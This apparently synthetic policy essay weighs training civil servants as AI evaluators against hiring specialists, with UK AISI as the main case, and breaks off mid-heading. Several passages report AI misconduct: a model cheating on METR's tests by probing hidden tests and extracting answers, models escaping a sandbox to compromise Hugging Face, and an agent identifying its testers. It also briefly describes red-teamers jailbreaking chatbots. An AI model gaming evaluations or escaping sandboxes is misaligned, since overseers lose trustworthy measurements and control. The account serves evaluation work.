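# Training career civil servants as technical AI evaluators

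## What an AI evaluator does and who might be trained to do it

A technical AI evaluator tests an AI model, or judges tests that other people have run on it, to find out what the model can do and how it fails. Most of the work is capability evaluations, which are structured tests of how well a model performs a defined set of tasks, such as answering factual questions or finding flaws in software. Some of it is red-teaming, in which the tester tries to make a model misbehave or fail, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Evaluators also spend a good deal of time reading the documentation that AI companies publish about their models, above all the system card, a report on the tests a company ran and the risks it found. Somebody outside the company has to judge whether the tests support the conclusions.

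Governments need AI evaluators. Agencies that buy AI products rely on someone's test results, and so do ministries that write rules for the companies that make them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models, the most capable models of the day. On its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it says that responsible action on AI requires "technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". UK AISI got much of that expertise by recruiting from outside. The alternative is to train existing officials, and whether they can learn the work depends a great deal on which part of it they are taught.

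Here, reading means judging results that others report, running means carrying out existing tests, and designing means building new ones. Official guidance divides the work in much the same way. NAAIMES (2026), the network through which government AI institutes share testing methods, wrote a best-practice document on automated tests that leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results.

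### Reading: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both figures are correct, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that earlier work stays available.

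| Reasoning effort | Score on the Standard harness | Score on the Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort (how much the model computes before it acts) as well as in harness. The 62.7% score was at maximum effort and the 99.9% score at high effort. Effort greatly affects scores on the Standard harness but hardly affects them on the adapter, which also cost less at every level of effort. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which is odd enough that a careful reader would want to know how many runs each cell is based on.

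The ARC-AGI-3 percentage depends on how few actions the player needs as well as how many games it wins. ARC Prize compares the player's actions with a human baseline, which it built from tests on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this leaves out people who failed the level, Astra is compared with the typical successful player.

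Professional readers got this wrong. The press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement but not near-perfection. More than a month earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score.

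ARC Prize reports both scores because they suit different decisions. The Standard harness runs every company's model through the same minimal interface, so its score is useful for choosing between suppliers. The adapter score is closer to what a customer gets when using the developer's own features. Neither score is much help in judging how a model would handle a ministry's casework, and ARC Prize itself cautions that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Officials can make these judgments without writing code, but they need to know that harnesses exist and can matter more than the model's own settings.

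### Running: the parts of a test and the arithmetic of a score

UK AISI develops Inspect, free software for running evaluations, with Meridian Labs. The documentation, UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, divides every test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for marking). The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solvers send the prompt and collect the reply, while the most elaborate run an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools. The scorer marks the answer. In these terms, the harness is mostly the solver, plus any tools and limits the tester attaches to it.

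The whole program for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, is about twenty lines long. One typed command runs it against a chosen model, and another opens a viewer for reading individual transcripts. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations for people who want to run tests without writing them, and an add-on lets an AI coding assistant monitor a run and analyse its logs. An official who is willing to learn a little Python, the language Inspect uses, can therefore easily learn to do the mechanical part of running evaluations.

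Running an evaluation also requires checking what its questions measure. An earlier edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* introduces the software with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. In one sample question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The answer is the pantry, but Hannah moved the sweater herself, so the question involves no false belief, as it would if the model had to say where Noah will look. Questions like the one about Hannah make good controls, but a dataset containing nothing else would measure memory rather than understanding of false beliefs. The person running the evaluation would find this out only by opening the dataset.

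Evaluators also need to check the scorer. Inspect can use a model to mark free-text answers, and the scorer in one of its tutorials uses the model under test as the marker unless the tester names another. Agent tests have more settings to check. In the documentation's capture-the-flag task, a standard exercise in computer security, the model gets a command line inside a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and must find a hidden string of text, with three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. The sandbox needs particular care because badly configured tests reached real systems in 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

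Changing the number of attempts can change a score more than using a better model would. A model with a 60% chance of completing a task on each try will succeed at least once in three tries 94% of the time. With five tries, it will succeed at least once 99% of the time, but all five will succeed only 8% of the time. Inspect can report results in any of these ways, and each is right for some purpose, since an attacker needs only one success but a benefits office needs the system to work every time.

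Once a score is in hand, the runner has to work out how much it can bear. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks. That is 60%, but the 200 tasks are a sample of all the tasks of the kind that somebody might have written, and a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how different. For a pass/fail score p on n tasks it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035,

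or 3.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score gives the conventional 95% interval, here about 53 to 67%. For pass/fail scores UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends a refinement, the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 120 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 53.1 to 66.5%, almost the same as the simple formula gives. The difference matters near the ends of the scale. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100%. Readers can also apply the interval to published results. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It gives a rate of 0% for Astra, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without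 production safeguards. Astra's true rate could be as high as 16% if the zero came from 20 runs, but only about 0.4% if it came from 1,000.

If a rival model passes 132 of the 200 tasks, or 66%, its interval is about 59 to 72%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. Overlap is only a rough guide, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself, which is six points with a standard error of about 4.8. That 95% interval runs from the rival being 3 points worse to 15 points better, so this result does not establish that the rival is better. A tester would need about 1,000 tasks per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true six-point gap by this method.

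The comparison takes less work if both models attempted the same tasks, since only the tasks that one passed and the other failed help show which is better. Suppose the rival passed 20 tasks that the first model failed, and failed 8 that the first model passed. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 times in 100, so the rival is probably better. If the counts were 50 and 38, the gap would still be six points, but chance would produce one at least that large about one time in four.

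Tasks also come in families. If the 200 were really 20 problems in ten wordings each, and the model got every wording of a problem right or every wording wrong, the tester would have only 20 independent results and an interval from 39 to 78%. Inspect can allow for this by computing clustered standard errors, which matter in ordinary testing. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a small software library for such calculations, cites work in which clustered errors were more than three times as large as those testers usually report, and warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently noise. A government statistician would already be familiar with these methods, though not with the subject matter.

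### Designing: what counts as a success

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The cause was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

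METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. This keeps illegitimate successes out of the score, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. That approach has some merit if the concern is what a model can bring about by any means available, but it also credits Sol with software engineering that it did not do. Discarding the attempts, a seemingly neutral choice, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

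The choice changes Sol's rank as well as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from the rival company Anthropic. It adds that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a full day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the longest task in the test.

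No formula can decide this. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, and instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR's scoring also depends on detecting cheating in the first place, since an undetected cheat counts as a success, and METR suspects that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. A designer has to foresee such problems, or at least notice them, and then say how much of the result still holds. Results can also be misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire without context could do in eight hours than to what an experienced professional does in a working day.

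There is no settled textbook for designing AI evaluations yet. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart, published draft guidance on one common type of test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), which draws lessons from maintaining Inspect's shared collection of tests, finds that the work requires specialised infrastructure and statistical rigour beyond ordinary software practice. The statistical methods are also still changing. In a 2026 report, NIST ran 22 models through three popular benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model could quantify uncertainty more efficiently than the usual methods.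 People can learn to design evaluations, but mostly by working beside those who already do it.

Red-teaming can involve either running or designing evaluations, so a certificate in "AI red-teaming" could mean skill in either. NAAIMES describes red-teaming as adversarial probing to find vulnerabilities, and notes that a tester can automate some of it. In a refusal test, for example, the tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how often the model declines. In Inspect, this takes a dataset, a simple solver and a scorer, so anyone who can run an evaluation can do it. Finding a weakness that nobody has written down is part of designing evaluations, because it takes a feel for how models fail and enough technical skill to turn a hunch into an attack that works repeatedly.

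### Talking about a field and working in it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes three levels of expertise an outsider may have in a technical field, which help to describe what training would have to produce. The levels are no expertise; interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with practitioners and analyse what they do; and contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the field.

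The prototype was Collins himself, who was not a physicist but spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and eventually argued with them about technical matters. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) claim that a person can learn to understand a practice through immersion in its language alone, and that this understanding can support technical judgement as good as a practitioner's, even though the person still cannot do the work. They offer the strongest version of this claim as a bold conjecture that may be wrong. If even the weaker version holds, an official could judge METR's treatment of cheating without being able to build METR's tests.

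The difficulty is that interactional expertise requires immersion among practitioners. Collins's immersion began in the mid-1990s, and the technical arguments came towards the end of that decade. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the book that sets out their scheme, ranks knowledge gained only from a field's literature below interactional expertise, because such a reader may not know what the field considers important. An official who studies system cards at a desk is in that position. Collins and Evans also suggest, though the idea still needs testing, that interactional expertise fades without continued contact with practitioners, and they object to a "lite" version of the concept that would let people claim it without the immersion.

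The fit with the three levels of evaluation skill is imperfect. Designing evaluations clearly takes contributory expertise. But with Inspect, a person can run a test with one command and very little understanding, and so can do the practical work of evaluation while knowing less about it than a good reader who has never used the software. A count of officials who "can run evaluations" may therefore include people who understand little about them.

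Trainees' starting points also matter. Generalists are career officials who work in policy, administration, procurement or law and have no technical specialism. They know what a system is for and the consequences of an error, but they lack programming skills and usually statistics. Adjacent-technical staff already work in data science, software, statistics or IT security, but not on evaluating AI. They find the interval calculation routine, but need to learn how models behave, what a harness does and how a test goes wrong.

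Adjacent-technical staff can draw on what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, the use in one field of what a person learned by practising another. Their example is the manager of a large scientific project who has worked in a related science and so knows from experience what a contribution involves. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) adds that the transfer succeeds only if the person also gains interactional expertise in the new field. A data scientist therefore still has to learn AI evaluation, but has less to learn than someone without a technical background.

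A July 2026 advert from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also suggests that the institute expects people with depth in one technical specialism to be able to develop it in another. *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* asks for a strong software engineer who need not be a career security specialist, and promises mentoring and a learning budget to build security knowledge on the job. The job is for a new recruit and involves protecting the institute's systems, not evaluating models. It also requires production-quality code from the first day, so the advert is no evidence that people without an existing technical specialism can develop such depth.

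### The case for training officials, and the case against

One argument for training is independence from the industry. METR is as independent as any outside tester, yet it evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government with its own evaluators depends less on such arrangements. This may not favor training over hiring, because specialists hired from outside work for the public just as much as retrained officials do, and both would still need access to the model through law or negotiation. But training can add evaluators who have not worked for the companies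 they test.

Knowledge of government is, to my mind, the better argument, and Collins and Evans's best-known example shows why.

After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to decide how farmers should manage their sheep. The farmers knew a great deal that the scientists did not about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. Collins and Evans conclude that two bodies of expertise can be combined even if only one side learns to understand the other, and that the side with that understanding is responsible for combining them. A benefits agency that must combine expertise in casework and AI evaluation therefore needs either an evaluator who understands casework or a caseworker who understands evaluation, and it already has plenty of caseworkers.

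Collins and colleagues argue, however, that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should not exercise the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. A trained reader can question a system card and explain to a minister what it leaves open. But when the dispute is over whether a test was sound, as with Sol, someone who can build tests ought to take part.

Supporters of training also expect career officials to stay. UK AISI's recruitment page carries endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director, so senior specialists do leave, though two departures prove little. But training may make officials easier to poach. The July advert offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, of which only £39,850 to £74,605 is ordinary base salary. The rest is a technical allowance, which makes up almost half of the total at the top of the range. That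 allowance is roughly what the institute thinks it must add to a civil service salary to attract such people. An official who acquires the same skills on an ordinary grade, without the allowance, has an obvious reason to look elsewhere, although the pay figures don't show how many officials leave.

The remaining objections concern time and depth. Existing week-long courses can teach the vocabulary of evaluation, but a week is probably too short to teach anyone to notice that a scorer is grading its own answers, and agencies cannot easily spare staff for the kind of immersion Collins had. Methods also date quickly. An official who learned in the spring of 2026 to look up a model's ARC-AGI-3 score would by the autumn have needed to know which of two scores to look up. Much of this matters less for adjacent-technical staff, and less for reading evaluations than for designing them, so a general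 verdict on "training civil servants to evaluate AI" is not very useful.

### Six measures for comparing programmes

Six measures make it possible to compare one programme with another, whether it trains officials or hires specialists.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Selection | Who got in, from what background, and how hard the entry test was |
| Duration | Weeks or years of teaching, and whether trainees left their normal jobs for it |
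| Depth | Whether people could read, run or design evaluations at the end, or do the equivalent in a neighbouring field |
| Job afterwards | Whether they moved into work that used the skill |
| Retention | Whether they stayed in government, and for how long |
| Cost | Money per person, including the salary of staff absent from their usual work |

Selection comes first because, if a programme admits only the strongest applicants, its results may reflect the entry test more than the teaching. Depth is the hardest to establish. Certificates are easy to count, but a marked practical test or a finished piece of work is much better evidence of what a person can do.

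## Hiring evaluators from outside: the UK AI Security Institute

Governments can hire people who already know how to evaluate AI models instead of training civil servants to do it, and UK AISI is the best-known example. Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, spent four months in 2023 building a team that could evaluate frontier models, which would not have been long enough to teach policy officials to design evaluations. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the Taskforce a permanent institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

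In 2024 the institute raised its hiring problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment into the civil service. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) summarises the business case from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department. DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed specialised AI skills that "could not be found across government".

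The claim about skills covers only what officials could already do in 2024, not what they could have learned. The Commission gives no details of how DSIT looked for the skills, and DSIT had an interest in making the case strong. Still, the claim is easy to believe, since few people anywhere had tested frontier models by then, and many of them worked for the companies that built the models. The need for speed, more than the lack of skills, ruled out training. That argument gets weaker every year, since the institute is now three years old and has had time to train somebody.

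Candidates also expected to be hired faster than the civil service usually manages. The Commission explains that people in this field normally go from application to first day in one week. It is unclear whether the institute has ever hired anyone that quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, its technical hiring process starts with a CV and a short written statement. Candidates then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. Some posts also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

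### How the exception works

Under section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments can normally appoint people to the civil service only on merit, after a fair and open competition (*Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, 2010). Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from this rule if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the civil service needs the exemption to take part in a government employment initiative (Civil Service Commission, *Exceptions*). UK AISI's case rested on the first ground.

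The Commission sorts exceptions into ten categories, one of which covers "highly specialist skills". Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments* reported that the Commission's draft of that category referred to skills "not readily available within the civil service", which sounds as if it was written with AI researchers in mind. The institute's senior recruits nevertheless came in under a different category, temporary appointments. The practical difference is small, because a department needs the Commission's approval for any fixed-term appointment by exception longer than two years.

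Departments can make most temporary appointments on their own authority, and the Commission audits them afterwards. The Commission must approve an appointment in advance if the job is at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (the director grade) or above, or if it pays at least the minimum for that band. Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, put that minimum at £97,000 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. UK AISI's engineers need this approval because of their pay rather than their rank. Their base salaries are all well below £97,000, so the Commission must be counting the allowance that the institute adds.

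This would have made hiring very slow, because DSIT would have had to find each well-paid engineer, write a business case for that person and wait for a decision, probably while a company was making a competing offer. Class approvals, which the Civil Service Commission piloted with the institute, give a department permission to make several exceptional appointments under set conditions before it has identified anyone (Civil Service Commission, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, 2025). The Commission also grants bulk approvals, which cover a group of people whom the department has already named. It describes both as rare, and grants them only for a "clear and compelling business need".

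The pilot began with a small number of hires. The conditions covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on whom it had appointed, and the Commission checked the reports against the conditions. As the Commission grew more confident, it raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

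As another safeguard, every six months the Commission publishes the names, job titles and lengths of appointment of people whom departments have appointed at Pay Band 2 or above under class and bulk approvals. In the list for April to September 2025, 15 of the 33 entries are UK AISI staff, all on 24-month terms. They include a head of testing, a head of alignment, several software and research engineers, a data scientist and a chief information security officer. The other 18 are secondees, mostly lawyers on loan from private firms to the competition regulator.

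These numbers are tiny compared with the total. Departments made 6,977 appointments by exception in 2023–24 (Civil Service World, *Appointments row*, 2024), and the Commission itself considered 442 between January and November 2025 (Owen, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, 2025). But the route is open to political challenge. In August 2024 the Commission opened two reviews of appointments by exception, after complaints that people with links to the Labour Party had got civil service jobs shortly after the general election. It found departments' processes largely satisfactory. Even so, an institute that relies on exceptions needs the regulator and ministers to keep tolerating them.

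Exceptions also affect existing officials, because a department that fills a post this way does not have to hold an open competition. A statistician in another ministry who could have learned the job may never get the chance to apply.

### Staff and pay

The institute's technical staff grew quickly, from over 30 on an early version of its website to more than 100 on its *About* page by 2026. The job advert *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed in April 2026 and still used the old name, AI Safety Institute, gives a total of around 250 staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, which probably refers to the technical staff alone. So about two in five staff are technical, and the rest work in policy, strategy and operations.

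The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while applicants for other posts must meet the civil service's ordinary nationality requirements. It also pays technical staff very differently from other staff. Technical staff can spend their allowance like any other pay, but the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base salary. The table compares the pay in the institute's 2025 advert for a research lead with the scale in its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 notice for technical applicants.

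| Level | Total pay, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2025 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £29,280–39,280 | £25,150–35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £42,505–52,505 | £37,645–47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £49,195–59,195 | £43,380–53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £56,230–66,230 | £50,395–60,395 |
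| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,230 | £70,395 |

Total pay did not change between the two adverts because the institute cut the allowance by exactly as much as it raised base salaries, which went up by about 8% at the top. At Level 7, the allowance fell from 53% of the total to 49%. Staff gained a little in pension contributions, about £1,700 a year at Level 7, but inflation reduced the value of new recruits' headline pay while AI companies were competing hard for the same people.

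Technical staff still earn much more than other civil servants. The deputy director who runs talent and operations for the institute starts on £81,000, which is less than a Level 4 engineer earns. The AI Security Institute's *Grants Manager* advert gives a salary of £54,415 to £64,995, and the top of that range is £5 below the lowest technical salary. Including the pension contribution, a technical specialist costs between about £77,000 and £167,000 a year, before payroll taxes, recruitment and computing. Even an expensive training programme can be cheap by comparison, provided it produces people who can do the same work.

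### Routes in for existing officials

Existing officials can join the institute, but its technical posts require experience that few of them have. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead* advert, for a job paying £125,000 to £135,000, is for an open competition and allows for candidates transferring from other departments. The job involves leading a research team, so the essential criteria include a record of leading cutting-edge research or technical programmes relevant to frontier AI. A government data scientist with a few years' experience would struggle to meet these criteria, and a generalist would be unable to meet them.

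Civil servants have better prospects in non-technical posts. Applicants for the deputy director post had to hold security clearance already, which favours people inside government, and the institute wanted someone comfortable with Treasury processes. Neither advert offers the post as a loan, the usual arrangement by which a civil servant works temporarily in another department and keeps a job to return to. The institute does take secondees, since it warns that their benefits may differ, but it does not specify which posts they fill. The eight openings it listed in October 2026 were overwhelmingly technical, judging by their titles, with engineering and research posts in areas such as chemical and biological risk.

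As a result, career officials and evaluators at the institute share a building but mostly do different jobs. The officials presumably pick up some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise by working among practitioners every day. That may be the institute's most useful contribution to training, although nobody seems to have measured it.

### What the hiring bought

The institute published its first results in May 2024, six months after its launch, on five models it did not name. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, some before release, according to the Russian-language news site ПульсХаб (2025). Outside hiring therefore gave the institute working evaluators within a year, faster than most people could learn to design evaluations from scratch.

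The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused direct requests, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and reported the weaknesses to the company. This work takes much more skill than counting refusals on a fixed list of prompts, because someone has to build the attack and know enough chemistry or biology to tell whether the answer would work.

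The institute can also evaluate new models quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from public release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. It reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

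Some of the institute's work examines its testing methods. Its researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on their research platform to find out how much it could learn about its surroundings. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters to anyone who tests models in a sandbox, because a model that recognises its tester may behave differently. An evaluator who knew only how to run Inspect would probably not have thought of this experiment.

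Ministers also pay attention to the institute. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter he had received from it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute had told him that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

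The institute's expertise has not given it full access to AI companies' work. It has no regulatory power, and the New York Times reports that companies do not tell it how they train and build their top models. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can judge only part of its work. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Civil servants trained as evaluators might get even less access if companies grant it partly because they respect the people doing the testing.

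### What it cost

The most predictable drawback is the two-year term. The terms of the 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list start to run out around spring 2027. The institute can then ask the Commission to extend an appointment, use a separate exception that converts suitable temporary staff to permanent ones, or expect people to compete for open posts such as the workstream lead job. All of these are possible, but other employers can easily recruit an evaluator who has 18 months of experience and no certainty about the next year.

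The institute's leadership has already changed a good deal. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023, started work in April 2024 and became chief scientist. About two years later he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit that will research AI alignment. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time role at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont was interim director for much of 2026, and by the end of November the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, whose names appear on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

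Neither Irving nor Leung left for an AI company, and both kept a connection, he as an adviser and she as vice-chair. This is weak evidence about other staff, because senior people with established reputations can more easily choose non-profits and fellowships, while a research engineer in their twenties has more to gain from a company's offer. DSIT (2026) publishes its decisions on new jobs for senior leavers, with any waiting period it imposes, so a director's move to an AI company should be on the public record, but an engineer's may not be. Without a turnover rate for technical staff, outsiders can't tell whether the institute keeps its evaluators longer than two years.

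The institute has several answers to the pay problem. According to the New York Times, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". This is an effective way to recruit, but these people eventually leave, so the institute has to keep replacing them. A specialist team seeks out researchers who would not normally consider government, and the institute offers them early access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and the freedom to publish. Irving argues that success also helps, because a team that gets results earns more freedom from the rest of government, and he thinks the friction has eased since he joined. The institute has had £66 million a year, and *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times reports that the government promised it another £120 million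 in October 2026.

Hiring from the industry also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he took the job. Leung had led a team at OpenAI, and Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience is a large part of why the institute is good at its work, but it means some of its evaluators test products built by former colleagues. Trained officials could have a similar conflict if they hoped to work for one of the companies later.

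### Outside hiring in the United States

The United States has tried outside hiring on a larger scale, with less focus on evaluation. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Its fields included software engineering, AI, cybersecurity and data analysis, but it had no separate track for evaluating models, so any testing its members do will depend on the agencies they join. Nine months before the announcement, the government had closed 18F, a unit of the General Services Administration that had built digital services for other agencies since 2014. About 90 people lost their jobs. 18F had survived two changes of president, but the administration dismantled it within weeks, and the agencies that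 relied on it lost the whole team at once. Skills spread among career officials in many departments would be harder to remove in one decision, although many ordinary federal employees also lost their jobs in 2025.

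## Retraining generalists for cybersecurity: the US Federal Cybersecurity Reskilling Academy

In November 2018, seven years before the Tech Force, the US government announced the Federal Cybersecurity Reskilling Academy, which would train existing officials with no IT background as cyber defense analysts in three months. These analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks and investigate any they find. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, ran the academy with the Education Department and the CIO Council, a committee of agencies' chief information officers. The academy's students were the kind of generalists that a course in AI evaluation would also have to teach.

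The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) distinguishes reskilling from upskilling, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Looking Inward for Talent* (2019). Reskilling prepares a person for a completely new occupation, as when an office clerk learns web development, while upskilling adds skills within the person's current occupation. The academy aimed to reskill people, which the federal pay system makes much harder than upskilling.

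### Choosing 30 people from 1,517

Any federal employee could apply except IT specialists and computer scientists. Margie Graves, the deputy federal chief information officer, had expected perhaps a couple of hundred applications. The academy received 1,517, according to AFCEA's *Nontechnical Professionals Follow Path to Cybersecurity Work*, an article by a director at the SANS Institute, the company that taught the course. Applicants wrote a personal statement and took SANS's aptitude test, after which 287 remained. Officials interviewed 50 of them and chose 30.

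The test measured aptitude rather than knowledge. SANS wanted tenacious, inquisitive people who could absorb information quickly. It thought many officials would make good security staff but never come forward because they have no skills to show. FedTech's *Cyber Reskilling Academy Attracts New Federal Security Pros* (2020) reports that the final cut, from 50 candidates to 30, depended partly on practical matters such as whether a candidate's manager agreed. The successful applicants had worked in law, budget analysis, engineering, law enforcement and event management, among other fields.

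Accounts of the academy give its class size as either 25 or 30. The plan was for 25 students, but after many people applied, the CIO Council used money from its budget to add five places with virtual training, as an official explained in Nextgov's *Class in Session for Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy* (2019). Some later accounts still use the planned figure. GovLoop, a news site for public servants, reports 24 people in the classroom and six online, for a total of 30.

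GovLoop also reports that about 66% of applicants held grades GS-12 to GS-15, the top four of the 15 grades on the General Schedule, the federal pay scale. The academy had attracted experienced, mid-career people and was training them for a junior job.

### Thirteen weeks and two certificates

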